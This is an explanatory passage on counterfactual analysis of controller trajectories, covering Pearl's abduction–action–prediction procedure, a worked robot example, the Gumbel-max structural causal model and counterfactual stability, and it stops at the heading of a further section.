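# Would another policy have avoided the violation? Counterfactual analysis of an observed trajectory

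## What is being asked, and how do abduction, action and prediction answer it?

Counterfactual analysis of a trajectory is a method for investigating whether a different controller would have avoided a failure under the same circumstances. The failure is a broken safety requirement in a system under automatic control, such as a robot, a vehicle or a program that doses a drug. A log records the states the system went through and what its controller did in each. The circumstances include everything that influenced the run apart from the controller, such as gusts of wind, a slippery floor or the way a patient's body happened to respond. Usually nobody measured them, so the investigator works them out from the log, as far as the log allows, and then runs the new controller under them.

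Courts have long asked questions of this form. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the example of malpractice, where establishing fault means showing that the injury would not have occurred "but for" a breach in the standard of care. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013, dating from 1994) lists fault diagnosis and the determination of liability among the uses of a calculus for such questions. The method still relies on that paper's central assumption that the hidden factors take the same values in the real course of events and in the imagined one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl put the calculation in a general form with three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. The second is more safely called the "action step", since "action" also refers to what a controller does.

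### A robot, its record and its requirement

Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, brought the question into formal verification, the branch of computer science that checks systems against precisely stated requirements. The later version of their work contains a robot simple enough to follow by hand. It moves in a plane, and its position, a pair of numbers, is its *state*. At each time step the controller chooses an *action*, which is the displacement it intends, and a random disturbance adds a displacement of its own:

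Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + Aₜ + Uₜ

Here Sₜ is the state at step t, Aₜ the action and Uₜ the disturbance. The *policy* is the rule, often learned, by which the controller chooses an action in each state. The *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions. A *safety requirement* is a condition that the trajectory must satisfy, and a *violation* is a breach of it. This robot must never enter the region where its first coordinate is at least 1 and its second is at least 2. The positions [1.3, 1.6] and [0.9, 5] are both permitted because each meets only one of these two conditions.

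The recorded run began at [0, 0]. The controller chose [0, 1], and the robot arrived at [0.1, 0.5]. The controller then chose [1, 1], and the robot arrived at [0.8, 1.75]. Finally, the controller chose [0, 0], the command to stand still, but the robot drifted to [1.3, 2.1], inside the forbidden region. The policy that produced this run is the *observed policy*. The investigator asks whether a different policy, the *alternative policy*, would have kept the robot out of that region.

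Engineers commonly describe such a system as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For the robot, an MDP would give the spread of likely landing points for each position and intended displacement. An engineer can use this to plan a route or estimate how often a policy fails. But an MDP has no variable for the disturbance that struck the robot on a particular run, so "the same circumstances" has no definite meaning in it.

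A *structural causal model* supplies one. It is a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and a hidden random input, called *exogenous noise*. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes these inputs as background conditions for which the model contains no explanatory mechanism. They contain all the randomness, so once they have values, the equations determine everything else. For the robot, the model consists of the transition equation above and a policy equation, Aₜ = π(Sₜ), which applies the policy π to the current state. The noise Uₜ may be arbitrarily complicated, provided the policy does not affect it.

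An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. In Pearl's basic case, the replacement is a constant, which sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) treats a policy change as an intervention that replaces the function that produces the actions with another function.

### The three steps, with the numbers

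Pearl states the procedure for any model and any evidence. Abduction updates the probabilities of the noise given the evidence. Action replaces the equations that the hypothesis concerns. Prediction computes the outcome from the altered model and the updated noise. Pearl also describes the steps in terms of time. The first explains the past, the second changes the course of history as little as the hypothesis requires, and the third predicts the future from there.

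In the **abduction** step, we solve the transition equation for Uₜ. The log records the other three quantities at every step, so Uₜ = Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ − Aₜ.

| Step | State | Action | Next state | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, −0.5] |
| 2 | [0.1, 0.5] | [1, 1] | [0.8, 1.75] | [−0.3, 0.25] |
| 3 | [0.8, 1.75] | [0, 0] | [1.3, 2.1] | [0.5, 0.35] |

In the first step the controller commanded a climb of 1 and the robot climbed 0.5, so the disturbance must have pushed it down by 0.5 and slightly to the right. In the third step the controller commanded no movement, and the disturbance alone carried the robot over both thresholds. The policy may still have contributed to the violation, because the robot's position before the third step depended on the controller's earlier actions.

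In the action step, the investigator replaces the observed policy's equation with the alternative policy's. The starting position, the transition equation and the three noise values stay the same.

**Prediction.** Now the model runs forward. At [0, 0] the alternative policy chooses [0, 0.5], half the original climb. The first disturbance was [0.1, −0.5], so the robot arrives at

[0, 0] + [0, 0.5] + [0.1, −0.5] = [0.1, 0].

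There the policy chooses [1, 1], as the observed policy did at this step, and the second disturbance brings the robot to

[0.1, 0] + [1, 1] + [−0.3, 0.25] = [0.8, 1.25].

At this position the policy chooses [−0.4, −0.2], a small retreat, and the third disturbance arrives with its full recorded force:

[0.8, 1.25] + [−0.4, −0.2] + [0.5, 0.35] = [0.9, 1.4].

The robot stays outside the forbidden region at every step, and at the end both coordinates fall short of their thresholds. Under the circumstances of that run, the alternative policy would have avoided the violation.

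The controller could have avoided the violation without the retreat by climbing less at the start. Suppose the investigator changes the first action to [0, 0.5] and keeps the other two as recorded. The robot again passes through [0.1, 0] and [0.8, 1.25], then makes no move of its own as the last gust pushes it to [1.3, 1.6]. Its first coordinate is over the line, exactly as in the record, but its second is 0.4 below, so the position is safe.

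Because actions and noise add up in this model, the final position shifts by the sum of the changes to the actions. The first alternative changes the actions by [−0.4, −0.7] in total, moving the final position from [1.3, 2.1] to [0.9, 1.4]. Most systems don't allow this shortcut, so the investigator must go through the steps one at a time.

It is good practice to also run the model forward with the observed policy, which should reproduce the recorded trajectory exactly. If it does not, the calculation contains an error. A match does not show that the transition equation is correct, because abduction assigns whatever the equation fails to explain to the noise, so a wrong equation also reproduces the trajectory exactly.

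### The alternative policy acts on the states it would have met

In the calculation above, the alternative policy chose its third action at [0.8, 1.25], a position that does not appear in the log. An easy mistake is to work out what the new policy would do in each recorded state and substitute those actions for the old ones. From the second step onwards, this can give the wrong actions, because the new policy would have been in a different state.

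Suppose a policy moves [0, 0.5] from the origin. Anywhere else, its move depends on the second coordinate: [1, 1] below 1, [0, 0.5] from 1 up to 1.5, and [−0.4, −0.2] from 1.5 upwards. In the recorded states [0, 0], [0.1, 0.5] and [0.8, 1.75], this policy produces the same three actions as before: [0, 0.5], [1, 1] and [−0.4, −0.2]. An investigator who inserted them would again compute a final position of [0.9, 1.4] and report that the policy avoids the violation.

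It does not. After two steps under this policy the robot is at [0.8, 1.25], too low for the retreat to begin. The policy therefore produces another climb of [0, 0.5], and the last disturbance carries the robot to [1.3, 2.1], where the recorded run ended. Both calculations used the same noise and the same policy, but the verdict reversed because the investigator applied the policy at different states.

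The notation of the structural causal model helps prevent this mistake because Sₜ in the policy equation always refers to the state in the run being computed. The same holds when the controller sees only part of the state and chooses actions based on its history of observations, as in the work of Buesing and colleagues. The new policy then takes the new history as its input, including observations caused by its own earlier actions.

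Some policies randomise. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) handles this by giving the policy equation its own noise variable, separate from the environment's. Buesing and colleagues keep the environment noise inferred from the record but draw new noise for the policy. The answer can then be a probability even when the circumstances are fully known. If an alternative policy chooses between [0, 0.5] and [0, 1] with equal probability at the first step and then repeats the recorded actions, it would have avoided this violation with probability one half.

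### Re-simulation answers another question

A more familiar way for engineers to compare two policies is to run each many times in a simulator, with new random disturbances every time, and count the violations. Applied to an incident, this is *re-simulation*. The alternative policy starts where the recorded run started but faces new disturbances, so the method doesn't use the information in the log about the actual ones.

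Unlike the counterfactual calculation, re-simulation requires a probability distribution for the noise. Suppose each coordinate of each disturbance is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.4, and the actions are fixed to keep the sums short. The final position is then the sum of the three actions plus the sum of three disturbances. The sum of the disturbances has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √3, about 0.69, in each coordinate.

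The recorded actions add up to [1, 2], which is exactly the corner of the forbidden region. Each coordinate ends above its threshold half the time, so the final state is unsafe with probability 0.25. The alternative actions add up to [0.6, 1.3]. To end up unsafe the robot would need a push of at least 0.4 in the first coordinate, which has probability 0.28, and of at least 0.7 in the second, which has probability 0.16. Together that makes about 0.04. (The robot can also enter the region earlier. For the state before the last the two figures are 0.25 and 0.09, so the risk over the whole run is higher than the final state alone suggests.)

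Re-simulation with the alternative actions gives about a 4 per cent chance of an unsafe ending, while the counterfactual answer is that those actions would have avoided the violation in the recorded run. Both are correct, because the 4 per cent is the risk for the next run, whose disturbances nobody knows yet.

The connection between the two is clearer if the investigator learns about the run in stages. Before she knows anything about it, she would put the chance of an unsafe ending under the alternative actions at 0.04. She then learns only that the recorded actions ended in a violation, which means the disturbances added up to zero or more in both coordinates. Any disturbances that would cause a violation under the alternative actions would also cause one under the recorded actions, so the chance rises to 0.04 divided by 0.25, or about 0.18. When she reads the whole log, she finds that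 the disturbances added up to [0.3, 0.1]. The alternative actions fail only if the totals are at least 0.4 in the first coordinate and 0.7 in the second, so the chance drops to zero. If she quoted 0.04 in an incident report, she would be ignoring the evidence from the run.

The two methods can also rank policies in opposite orders. The five action sequences below are each combined first with the noise recovered from the log and then with fresh Gaussian noise. With the recovered noise, none of them enters the region before the final step.

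| Actions | End with the recovered noise | Violation in this run | Chance of an unsafe end with fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1], [1, 1], [0, 0] (recorded) | [1.3, 2.1] | yes | 0.25 |
| [0, 0.5], [1, 1], [−0.4, −0.2] | [0.9, 1.4] | no | 0.04 |
| [0, 0.5], [1, 1], [0, 0] | [1.3, 1.6] | no | 0.12 |
| [0, 0.95], [0.8, 1], [0, 0] | [1.1, 2.05] | yes | 0.18 |
| [0, 1], [0.65, 2], [0, 1] | [0.95, 4.1] | no | 0.31 |

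The fourth sequence is safer on average than the recorded one, but it would not have prevented the violation in this run. The fifth is the most dangerous of the five, even though it would have missed the region by 0.05 in this run. An operator who adopted it because it "would have prevented the accident" would have more accidents over future runs.

Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, describes the opposite error as a constant temptation in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and reward. Experiments show that one action tends to bring about a reward and that another tends to prevent it. Someone takes the second, gets no reward, and concludes that the first would have earned it. Pearl accepts this inference when the action determines the reward, but rejects it when the experimental result is an average over unmeasured factors. In his counterexample, a player guesses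 the toss of a fair coin and wins or loses a dollar. Experiments would show that both guesses win half the time, yet a player who has just won can be certain that the other guess would have lost.

Buesing and colleagues prove that if the model is right, averaging the counterfactual results over recorded runs gives the same distribution as simulating the new policy directly. An investigator who repeated the three steps on thousands of the robot's runs with the recorded actions, including the safe ones, would therefore find that the alternative actions end unsafely in about 4 per cent of them. Oberst and Sontag use this relation to split the average difference in outcome between a learned treatment policy and the physicians' actual decisions into differences for individual patients, so that doctors can review the cases where the learned policy would supposedly have changed the outcome most.

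The right calculation depends on the decision the investigator faces. If she must choose the policy for next month's runs, re-simulation is the right tool because the disturbances will be new. If she must establish whether the observed policy was to blame for this violation, or whether a proposed repair would have worked in the case that prompted it, she needs the counterfactual. Kazemi and Paoletti add a practical reason to use the counterfactual when the recorded path is rare. Simulations of the alternative policy will hardly ever reproduce the circumstances that generated such a path, so they provide almost no information about it, however many she runs.

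An engineer can check the 4 per cent average by building the robot and running it a thousand times, but no experiment can repeat the recorded run with the same gusts and another policy. Pearl compares this to a patient, who cannot be tested both with and without the treatment. The verdict "avoided" therefore depends far more on the transition equation than the average does.

On the other hand, the counterfactual depends less on the distribution of the noise. Only the re-simulation used the standard deviation of 0.4 and the Gaussian shape. If a steady wind had pushed the robot the same way at every step, the three disturbances would not have been independent and both 0.25 and 0.04 would be wrong, but the counterfactual path would be the same. More generally, Buesing and colleagues expect counterfactual evaluation to beat ordinary simulation, even for estimating averages, when the transition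 equations are accurate but the distribution of the noise is hard to model.

### When abduction is exact

All of this worked because each transition could have come from only one value of the noise. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez state the condition for continuous states in general. Write the transition equation as sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ). The model is *bijective* if, for any given state and action, g matches noise values and next states one to one, so that an inverse function recovers the noise: uₜ = g⁻¹(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). Abduction then returns a single value instead of a spread of possible ones. The state that would have followed some other state s and action a at that step is

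s′ = g(s, a, g⁻¹(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)),

with no randomness left in it. For the robot the formula reduces to s′ = s + a + (sₜ₊₁ − sₜ − aₜ), the sum carried out above.

Additive noise is the simplest member of this class. Another is the location-scale model, in which the size of the disturbance varies with the state and the action. To recover the noise in this model, the investigator subtracts the expected next state from the observed one and divides the remainder by the scale, which must never be zero. The recovered noise is exact only for the assumed equation. A wrong equation also yields a single noise value for each step, and models that fit the same data equally well can differ in what that value implies.

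The log must also be complete. If the robot's recorder had missed the second state, the investigator could recover only the sum of the first two disturbances, [−0.2, −0.25]. She could still compute the final position for a fixed list of actions. But she could not tell where the robot stood after the first step, so she could not determine what a policy that reads the state would have done next. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez also assume that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the next state. This assumption matters most when someone has to estimate the transition equation from logs. For example, if a driver brakes whenever he feels a gust coming, braking will appear in the data to cause drifting.

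Adding a wall to the robot example shows what happens when the noise has no unique solution. If the wall is at 1.3 in the first coordinate and the robot stops when it touches it, the log is the same as before, but the last disturbance in that coordinate may have been 0.5 or any larger amount, since every such push leaves the robot against the wall. Under the first alternative policy, the final second coordinate is still 1.4, so the robot is certain to be safe however large the disturbance was. Under the fifth sequence in the table, a push of 0.55 or more would have taken the robot into the region. With the Gaussian noise from before, a push known to be at least 0.5 is at least 0.55 with probability 0.80. Without the wall, this sequence definitely avoided the violation; with it, the violation would still have happened with probability 0.80, and this figure does depend on the distribution of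 the noise.

Pearl's procedure covers such cases because abduction, in its general form, updates probabilities and need not single out one value. In his example, a fire needs both oxygen and a lit match, and two independent fair coins decide whether each is present. If someone strikes a match without knowing anything else about the room, the probability of a fire is one half. Now suppose the only evidence is that there is no fire. This rules out one of the four equally likely combinations, the one with both oxygen and a lit match. Oxygen is present in one of the remaining three, so if someone had struck a match, the probability of a fire would have been one third.

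Then Pearl lets the second coin copy the first. Striking a match in an experiment still produces a fire half the time. But if nothing is burning, both match and oxygen must be missing, so striking a match could not have started a fire. The two versions give the same experimental results but different counterfactual answers. So when abduction leaves several noise values possible, the investigator also has to know how the hidden factors depend on one another.

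A system that moves at random between discrete states is nearly always like the robot at the wall. It has only a few possible next states, and a range of noise values leads to each, so the log never shows which value in that range occurred.

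## How is the noise inferred when the system moves between discrete states?

In one example, a light is either On or Off, and at each step the controller either presses the switch or does nothing. Pressing the switch changes the state with probability 0.9; otherwise the switch sticks. If the controller does nothing, the light changes by itself with probability 0.1. The safety requirement is that the light stays On.

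Suppose the light was on, the controller did nothing, and the light went off. To turn this MDP into a structural causal model, the investigator needs an equation in which hidden noise determines the outcome. One option is to use a number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the controller does nothing, a light that was on goes off when U is at most 0.1 and stays on otherwise. As with the robot at the wall, the log is consistent with a range of noise values, here every U up to 0.1.

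For any given value of the noise, the recorded transition is either certain or impossible. So, by Bayes' rule, the investigator deletes the values that contradict the record and rescales the rest:

P(u | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = P(u) / P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) if f(sₜ, aₜ, u) = sₜ₊₁, and 0 otherwise,

where f is the transition equation. In the example this leaves U spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and prediction then gives a probability for each next state.

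A single uniform number is enough to represent the noise when there are two possible outcomes. With more than two, the modeller has to assign the outcomes to adjacent intervals between 0 and 1, and Oberst and Sontag show that different orders can fit the data equally well but give different counterfactual answers. They propose a mechanism that does not depend on the order.

### The Gumbel-max model

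In the *Gumbel-max model*, every possible next state s has its own noise variable:

Sₜ₊₁ = argmax over s of { log P(s | Sₜ, Aₜ) + Gₛ,ₜ }

P(s | Sₜ, Aₜ) is the transition probability from the MDP. The variables Gₛ,ₜ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell-shaped distribution in which the probability of a value below g is exp(−e⁻ᵍ). To produce a draw, a computer generates a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(−log u). Each state's score is the logarithm of its probability plus its noise, and "argmax" picks the state with the highest score. An unlikely state therefore needs more noise than a likely one to reach the same score, and a state with probability zero is never picked because its score is minus infinity.

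Each time step has one set of noise values, with one value per possible next state. The same values apply whatever state the system is in and whatever action the controller chooses, which links the counterfactual transition to the observed one.

Economists used the formula before it was applied to counterfactuals, to describe a consumer who picks the option with the highest utility, part of which the economist cannot see. Oberst and Sontag keep the mechanism but take the probabilities from the MDP, so an investigator can add it to any probabilistic model with discrete states, including one fitted by someone else for another purpose. Nothing in a light switch corresponds to a Gumbel variable, so the model has to be justified by how it behaves.

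### The same model as a race

Gumbel variables are hard to calculate with by hand. *Lost Relatives of the Gumbel Trick* (Balog, Tripuraneni and colleagues, 2017) derives them from a race between clocks, which is much easier to work with.

Let Eₛ = exp(−Gₛ). Because Gₛ has a Gumbel distribution, Eₛ exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, so it is an exponential variable with mean 1. If pₛ is the probability of a transition to state s, the score log pₛ + Gₛ equals −log(Eₛ / pₛ), so the state with the highest score is the one with the smallest Eₛ / pₛ.

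We can picture a countdown for each possible next state s. It starts at Eₛ and runs down at speed pₛ, so it reaches zero at time Eₛ / pₛ. The system moves to the state whose countdown reaches zero first. The starting values are the noise, and the current state and action determine only the speeds.

This picture shows why the model reproduces the transition probabilities. The countdown for state i rings at time t with density pᵢ exp(−pᵢt). Each other countdown j is still running at that time with probability exp(−pⱼt). The speeds add up to 1, so the product of all these terms is

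pᵢ exp(−t).

Summing this over all times t gives pᵢ, the probability in the MDP. The product also splits into a factor for the winner and a factor for the time, so the time of the first ring is exponential with mean 1 whichever state wins. The log records which state won, so it contains no information about the time.

### Drawing noise that fits the record

Oberst and Sontag describe two ways to draw noise from the distribution that abduction requires. The simpler is rejection sampling. The computer draws a full set of Gumbel variables, works out which state wins, and discards the set unless the winner is the recorded next state. The sets it keeps follow the right distribution. The less likely the recorded transition, the more attempts this takes. For the light that went off by itself, the computer needs ten attempts on average per usable set, but for a transition with probability 0.0001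 it needs ten thousand. Accident logs are likely to contain such rare transitions.

The other method wastes no draws. The winning score is independent of which state won and itself follows a standard Gumbel distribution, so the computer can draw this maximum first and fill in the rest below it. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, write the steps out:

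1. Draw the maximum M from the standard Gumbel distribution.
2. For the recorded next state i, set Gᵢ = M − log pᵢ.
3. For every other state j, draw a uniform number V and set Gⱼ = −log(pⱼ e⁻ᴹ − log V).

The last line produces a Gumbel variable truncated so that state j's score stays below M. The countdowns show where it comes from. Let τ = e⁻ᴹ be the time of the first ring. The winning countdown must have started at pᵢτ, because it ran at speed pᵢ and reached zero at τ. Every other countdown has run down by pⱼτ and still has something left. Exponential variables have no memory, so what is left is again exponential with mean 1, however long the countdown has been running. *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) uses the same property to keep drawing from clocks that have not yet rung. In short:

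Eᵢ = pᵢτ for the recorded state, and Eⱼ = pⱼτ + Xⱼ for every other state, with fresh exponential Xⱼ.

In a different record, the light was on, the controller pressed the switch, and the light went off. Would it have stayed on if the controller had done nothing? The table shows two of the sampler's draws, both with V = 0.6 in the third step. The scores are for doing nothing, so log 0.1 is added to the noise for Off and log 0.9 to the noise for On.

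| Maximum M | Noise for Off | Noise for On | Score of Off | Score of On | Light after doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.56 | −1.70 | 0.45 | On |
| 3.0 | 3.11 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.56 | Off |

In the first draw, doing nothing avoids the violation. In the second, the noise favours Off so strongly that the light goes off anyway. Both draws are consistent with the log, so the investigator repeats the procedure many times and reports the share of draws that end in each state. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) uses this share as an unbiased estimate of the counterfactual transition probability. With 1,000 draws, its standard error here is about 0.01.

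*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) points out that the calculation needs only two rows of the MDP's transition table: the row for the recorded state and action, which determines the noise, and the row for the state and action in the alternative run.

### When can the outcome change?

Oberst and Sontag chose this mechanism because it has a property they call *counterfactual stability*. Suppose outcome i occurred. Let p be the probabilities of the outcomes under the recorded action and p′ those under the alternative. The model is counterfactually stable if the outcome could not have been j instead whenever

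p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ.

The recorded outcome can therefore be replaced only by one whose probability rose by a larger factor. If the alternative action makes only the recorded outcome more likely, that outcome would still have occurred. But if its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while another outcome's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the other outcome may have occurred instead, even though the recorded one also became more likely.

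The countdowns give a short proof. Countdown i rang before countdown j, so Eᵢ / pᵢ < Eⱼ / pⱼ. The alternative action changes the speeds but not the starting values, so it divides the ringing time of i by p′ᵢ / pᵢ and that of j by p′ⱼ / pⱼ. If the first divisor is at least as large as the second, i still rings before j, so j cannot win. The original proof makes the same argument with the scores, subtracting one inequality from the other to cancel the Gumbel terms.

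Stability is a substantive assumption that no data can test. It is plausible where outcomes have some inertia and change only if something pushes the system towards a different one.

### The light switch in both directions

In the earlier example, the light went off although the controller did nothing. Pressing the switch would have raised the probability of Off from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowered that of On from 0.9 to 0.1. By stability, the light would still have gone off with probability 1. In the race, Off rang at some time τ and On would have rung later. At the new speeds, Off rings at τ/9 and On only after 9τ, so Off still rings first. Re-simulation would give the light a 10 per cent chance of staying on, because it does not use the observed outcome of this run.

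In the opposite case the controller pressed the switch and the light went off. Doing nothing lowers the probability of Off from 0.9 to 0.1, so stability allows the outcome to change without saying how often it does. The race supplies the number. Off rang at τ when its speed was 0.9, so its countdown started at 0.9τ. The countdown for On started at 0.1τ + X. With the speeds for doing nothing, the ringing times are

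- Off: 0.9τ / 0.1 = 9τ
- On: (0.1τ + X) / 0.9

Off still wins if 0.1τ + X > 8.1τ, or X > 8τ, which has probability exp(−8τ) for a given τ. Averaging exp(−aτ) over an exponential τ with mean 1 gives 1/(1 + a). With a = 8, the light would have gone off anyway with probability 1/9, or about 0.11, compared with 0.1 before conditioning on the record. If the controller had done nothing, it would have avoided the violation with probability 8/9.

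When there are only two outcomes, assuming *binary monotonicity* gives the same number more quickly. This is the assumption that an action that makes an outcome more likely on average never prevents it in a single case. Epidemiologists often assume this of risk factors. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee, 2021) gives the example of exposure to a risk factor that never protects anyone from the disease.

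For the light, the assumption means that whenever it would turn off by itself, it would also turn off if the controller pressed the switch. In 10 of every 100 sets of circumstances, the light turns off whether or not the controller presses. In 80 it turns off only if the controller presses, and in 10 it stays on either way. Once the investigator knows that the controller pressed and the light turned off, she can rule out the last 10. The light would have turned off anyway in 10 of the remaining 90, which again gives a probability of 1/9. This is slightly higher than 0.1 only because she ruled out the cases where the light stays on either way.

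This agreement follows from Oberst and Sontag's proof that, with two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies binary monotonicity. If p′ ≥ p for one outcome, then p′(1 − p) ≥ p(1 − p′), so its probability is multiplied by at least as large a factor as that of the other outcome. Any stable mechanism for the light therefore gives 1 and 1/9, whether or not it uses the Gumbel distribution. The uniform number U from the beginning of the section gives the same values, provided that the light goes off at low values of U under both actions.

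The same reasoning covers all four possible records of a light that starts On.

| Recorded action and result | Alternative | Off with fresh noise | Off with the inferred noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, Off | press | 0.9 | 1 |
| nothing, On | press | 0.9 | 8/9 |
| press, Off | nothing | 0.1 | 1/9 |
| press, On | nothing | 0.1 | 0 |

As with the robot, averaging over the possible records recovers the ordinary probabilities. For pressing, the average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.9.

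### Three outcomes and a patient

With three or more outcomes, stability alone no longer determines the counterfactual outcome, which also depends on the details of the mechanism. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, give a medical example. Without treatment, a patient's outcome is bad, better or best with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With treatment, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A patient went untreated and had the outcome "better". Even if doctors know that the treatment never leaves anyone worse off, stability permits the counterfactual outcome "bad", because treatment lowers the probability of "better" by a third and leaves that of "bad" unchanged.

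Haugh and Singal show only that "bad" is possible. The race can also be used to calculate its probability under the Gumbel-max model. The countdown for "better" ran at speed 0.3 and rang at τ, so its initial value was 0.3τ. With treatment its speed is 0.2, so it rings at 1.5τ. The countdown for "bad" keeps its speed of 0.2 and can ring at any time after τ. The countdown for "best" speeds up from 0.5 to 0.6 and can ring at any time after 0.83τ.

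"Better" survives if neither of the others rings before 1.5τ. This has probability exp(−0.1τ) × exp(−0.4τ), which averages to 1/1.5, or 67 per cent. For "bad" to win, "best" must still be running at τ, which has probability exp(−0.1τ). One of the two must then ring before 1.5τ, with probability 1 − exp(−0.4τ), and that ring must belong to "bad", with probability 0.2/0.8. The average is

¼ × (1/1.1 − 1/1.5) = 2/33, or about 6 per cent.

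The remaining 27 per cent goes to "best". The Gumbel-max model therefore gives a 6 per cent probability that the treatment would have harmed this patient, although by assumption it harms nobody. Checking the transition probabilities would not reveal the error, because the model reproduces them exactly.

The missing condition, which Haugh and Singal call *pathwise monotonicity*, is that a better intervention never leads to a worse outcome in the individual case. An investigator who is confident that it holds can use a mechanism that respects the order of the outcomes. One such mechanism draws a single uniform number and assigns ranges of values to the outcomes, from worst to best. This patient's number lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Under treatment, values up to 0.4 give "better" and higher ones give "best", so the patient would have a 67 per cent chance of "better", a 33 per cent chance of "best"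 and no chance of "bad".

### Later mechanisms

Sinnott and colleagues build this idea into a general method for ordered outcomes such as risk grades. They add one Gaussian noise value to a hidden score, and fixed thresholds divide the score into grades. Using artificial systems with known counterfactuals, they also measured the error caused by choosing the wrong model. When they applied the Gumbel-max model to ordered outcomes, the counterfactual error was roughly three times as large, even though the model fitted the observations about equally well. More data improved the fit but did not remove the error. Imposing a false order on unordered outcomes made the fit worse, so an investigator might notice that mistake in the data, but not the first one.

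Vlontzos and colleagues also assume an ordering, in their case of both actions and outcomes. They prove that this assumption, *counterfactual ordering*, forces the transition equation to be monotonic, and they train neural networks under that constraint. They leave the analyst to decide whether the assumption suits the system.

A different approach lets the purpose of the analysis select the mechanism. Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, start from a formula for the probability that outcome i occurs under both actions in the Gumbel-max model:

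1 / (1 + Σ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, p′ⱼ/p′ᵢ)), summed over all j other than i.

For Off in the light example, this is 1/(1 + 9) = 1/10. Dividing by 0.9, the probability of the record, gives 1/9 again. In the medical example, summing the formula over the three outcomes shows that 88 per cent of patients have the same outcome either way, compared with 90 per cent under the best possible mechanism. So the Gumbel-max model changes outcomes slightly more often than the probabilities require. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that the best mechanism for a given pair of distributions can at most double the Gumbel-max model's share of unchanged outcomes, and that no single mechanism is best for every pair when there are three or more outcomes.

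Lorberbom and colleagues' mechanism first draws a hidden category whose probabilities do not depend on the action, then runs a Gumbel-max race with speeds specific to that category. Training adjusts these speeds without changing the overall transition probabilities, usually to minimise the variance of the difference in reward between the recorded and the alternative action. In one test with randomly generated rewards, the variance was 0.50 for Gumbel-max, 0.21 for the learned mechanism and 0.11 for the theoretical optimum. Low variance helps to estimate an average from few samples, but it is not evidence about what would have happened in a particular run. Lorberbom and colleagues accept that no experiment could confirm their choice of mechanism.

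Haugh and Singal found other mechanisms that satisfy stability, so stability alone does not single out the Gumbel-max model. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a sufficient condition from the theory of choice, the *Thurstone* decision process. In this process, each option has a fixed score, independent noise is added to each score, and the system picks the option with the highest total. If a system works this way and its probabilities have the usual exponential form, the noise must be Gumbel. This may be a fair description of a program that picks words by adding random numbers to scores, but for a patient or a light switch it is another assumption.

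### The same noise in another state

So far the alternative action started from the recorded state. In a longer run, the alternative policy may already have led to a different state, and the inferred noise must then determine a transition from a state that isn't in the log. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which a system moves from state 0 to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the log shows a move to state 1. This record gives no reason to favour state 0 over state 2 or the reverse. Yet from another starting state, the Gumbel-max model gives state 2 an even higher probability than the MDP does.

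The countdowns explain the effect. Suppose that from the other starting state the system can reach only states 0 and 2, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Neither state's countdown had reached zero by time τ in the recorded run, so both started at 0.3τ or more. Counting down the first 0.3τ takes 1.5τ for state 0, at speed 0.2, but only 0.375τ for state 2, at speed 0.8. Because state 2 gets through this part sooner, its probability rises from 0.8 to 0.89, and that of state 0 falls from 0.2 to 0.11.

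Gumbel-max answers also depend on which outcomes the modeller treats as the same category in two different states. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) notes that the order in which she lists the categories does not affect the answers.

In the first record, the light was on, the controller did nothing, and the light went off. In an alternative run, the light is already off at this step and the controller presses the switch to turn it on. The probabilities are 0.1 for Off and 0.9 for On, the same as in the recorded step, so the same noise gives the same result and the light certainly stays off. But the modeller could equally have called the two outcomes "change" and "no change". The recorded outcome is then "change", its probability rises from 0.1 in the recorded step to 0.9 in the alternative run, and the light certainly comes on.

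Both versions reproduce every transition probability, and each is counterfactually stable in its own terms. The first would suit a power cut, which keeps the light off whatever the controller does, and the second would suit a loose switch that flips at the slightest touch. The robot's equation also involved a choice of this sort, namely that the disturbance would have displaced the robot by the same amount from any position.

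## How is the question put to a whole trajectory and a safety requirement?

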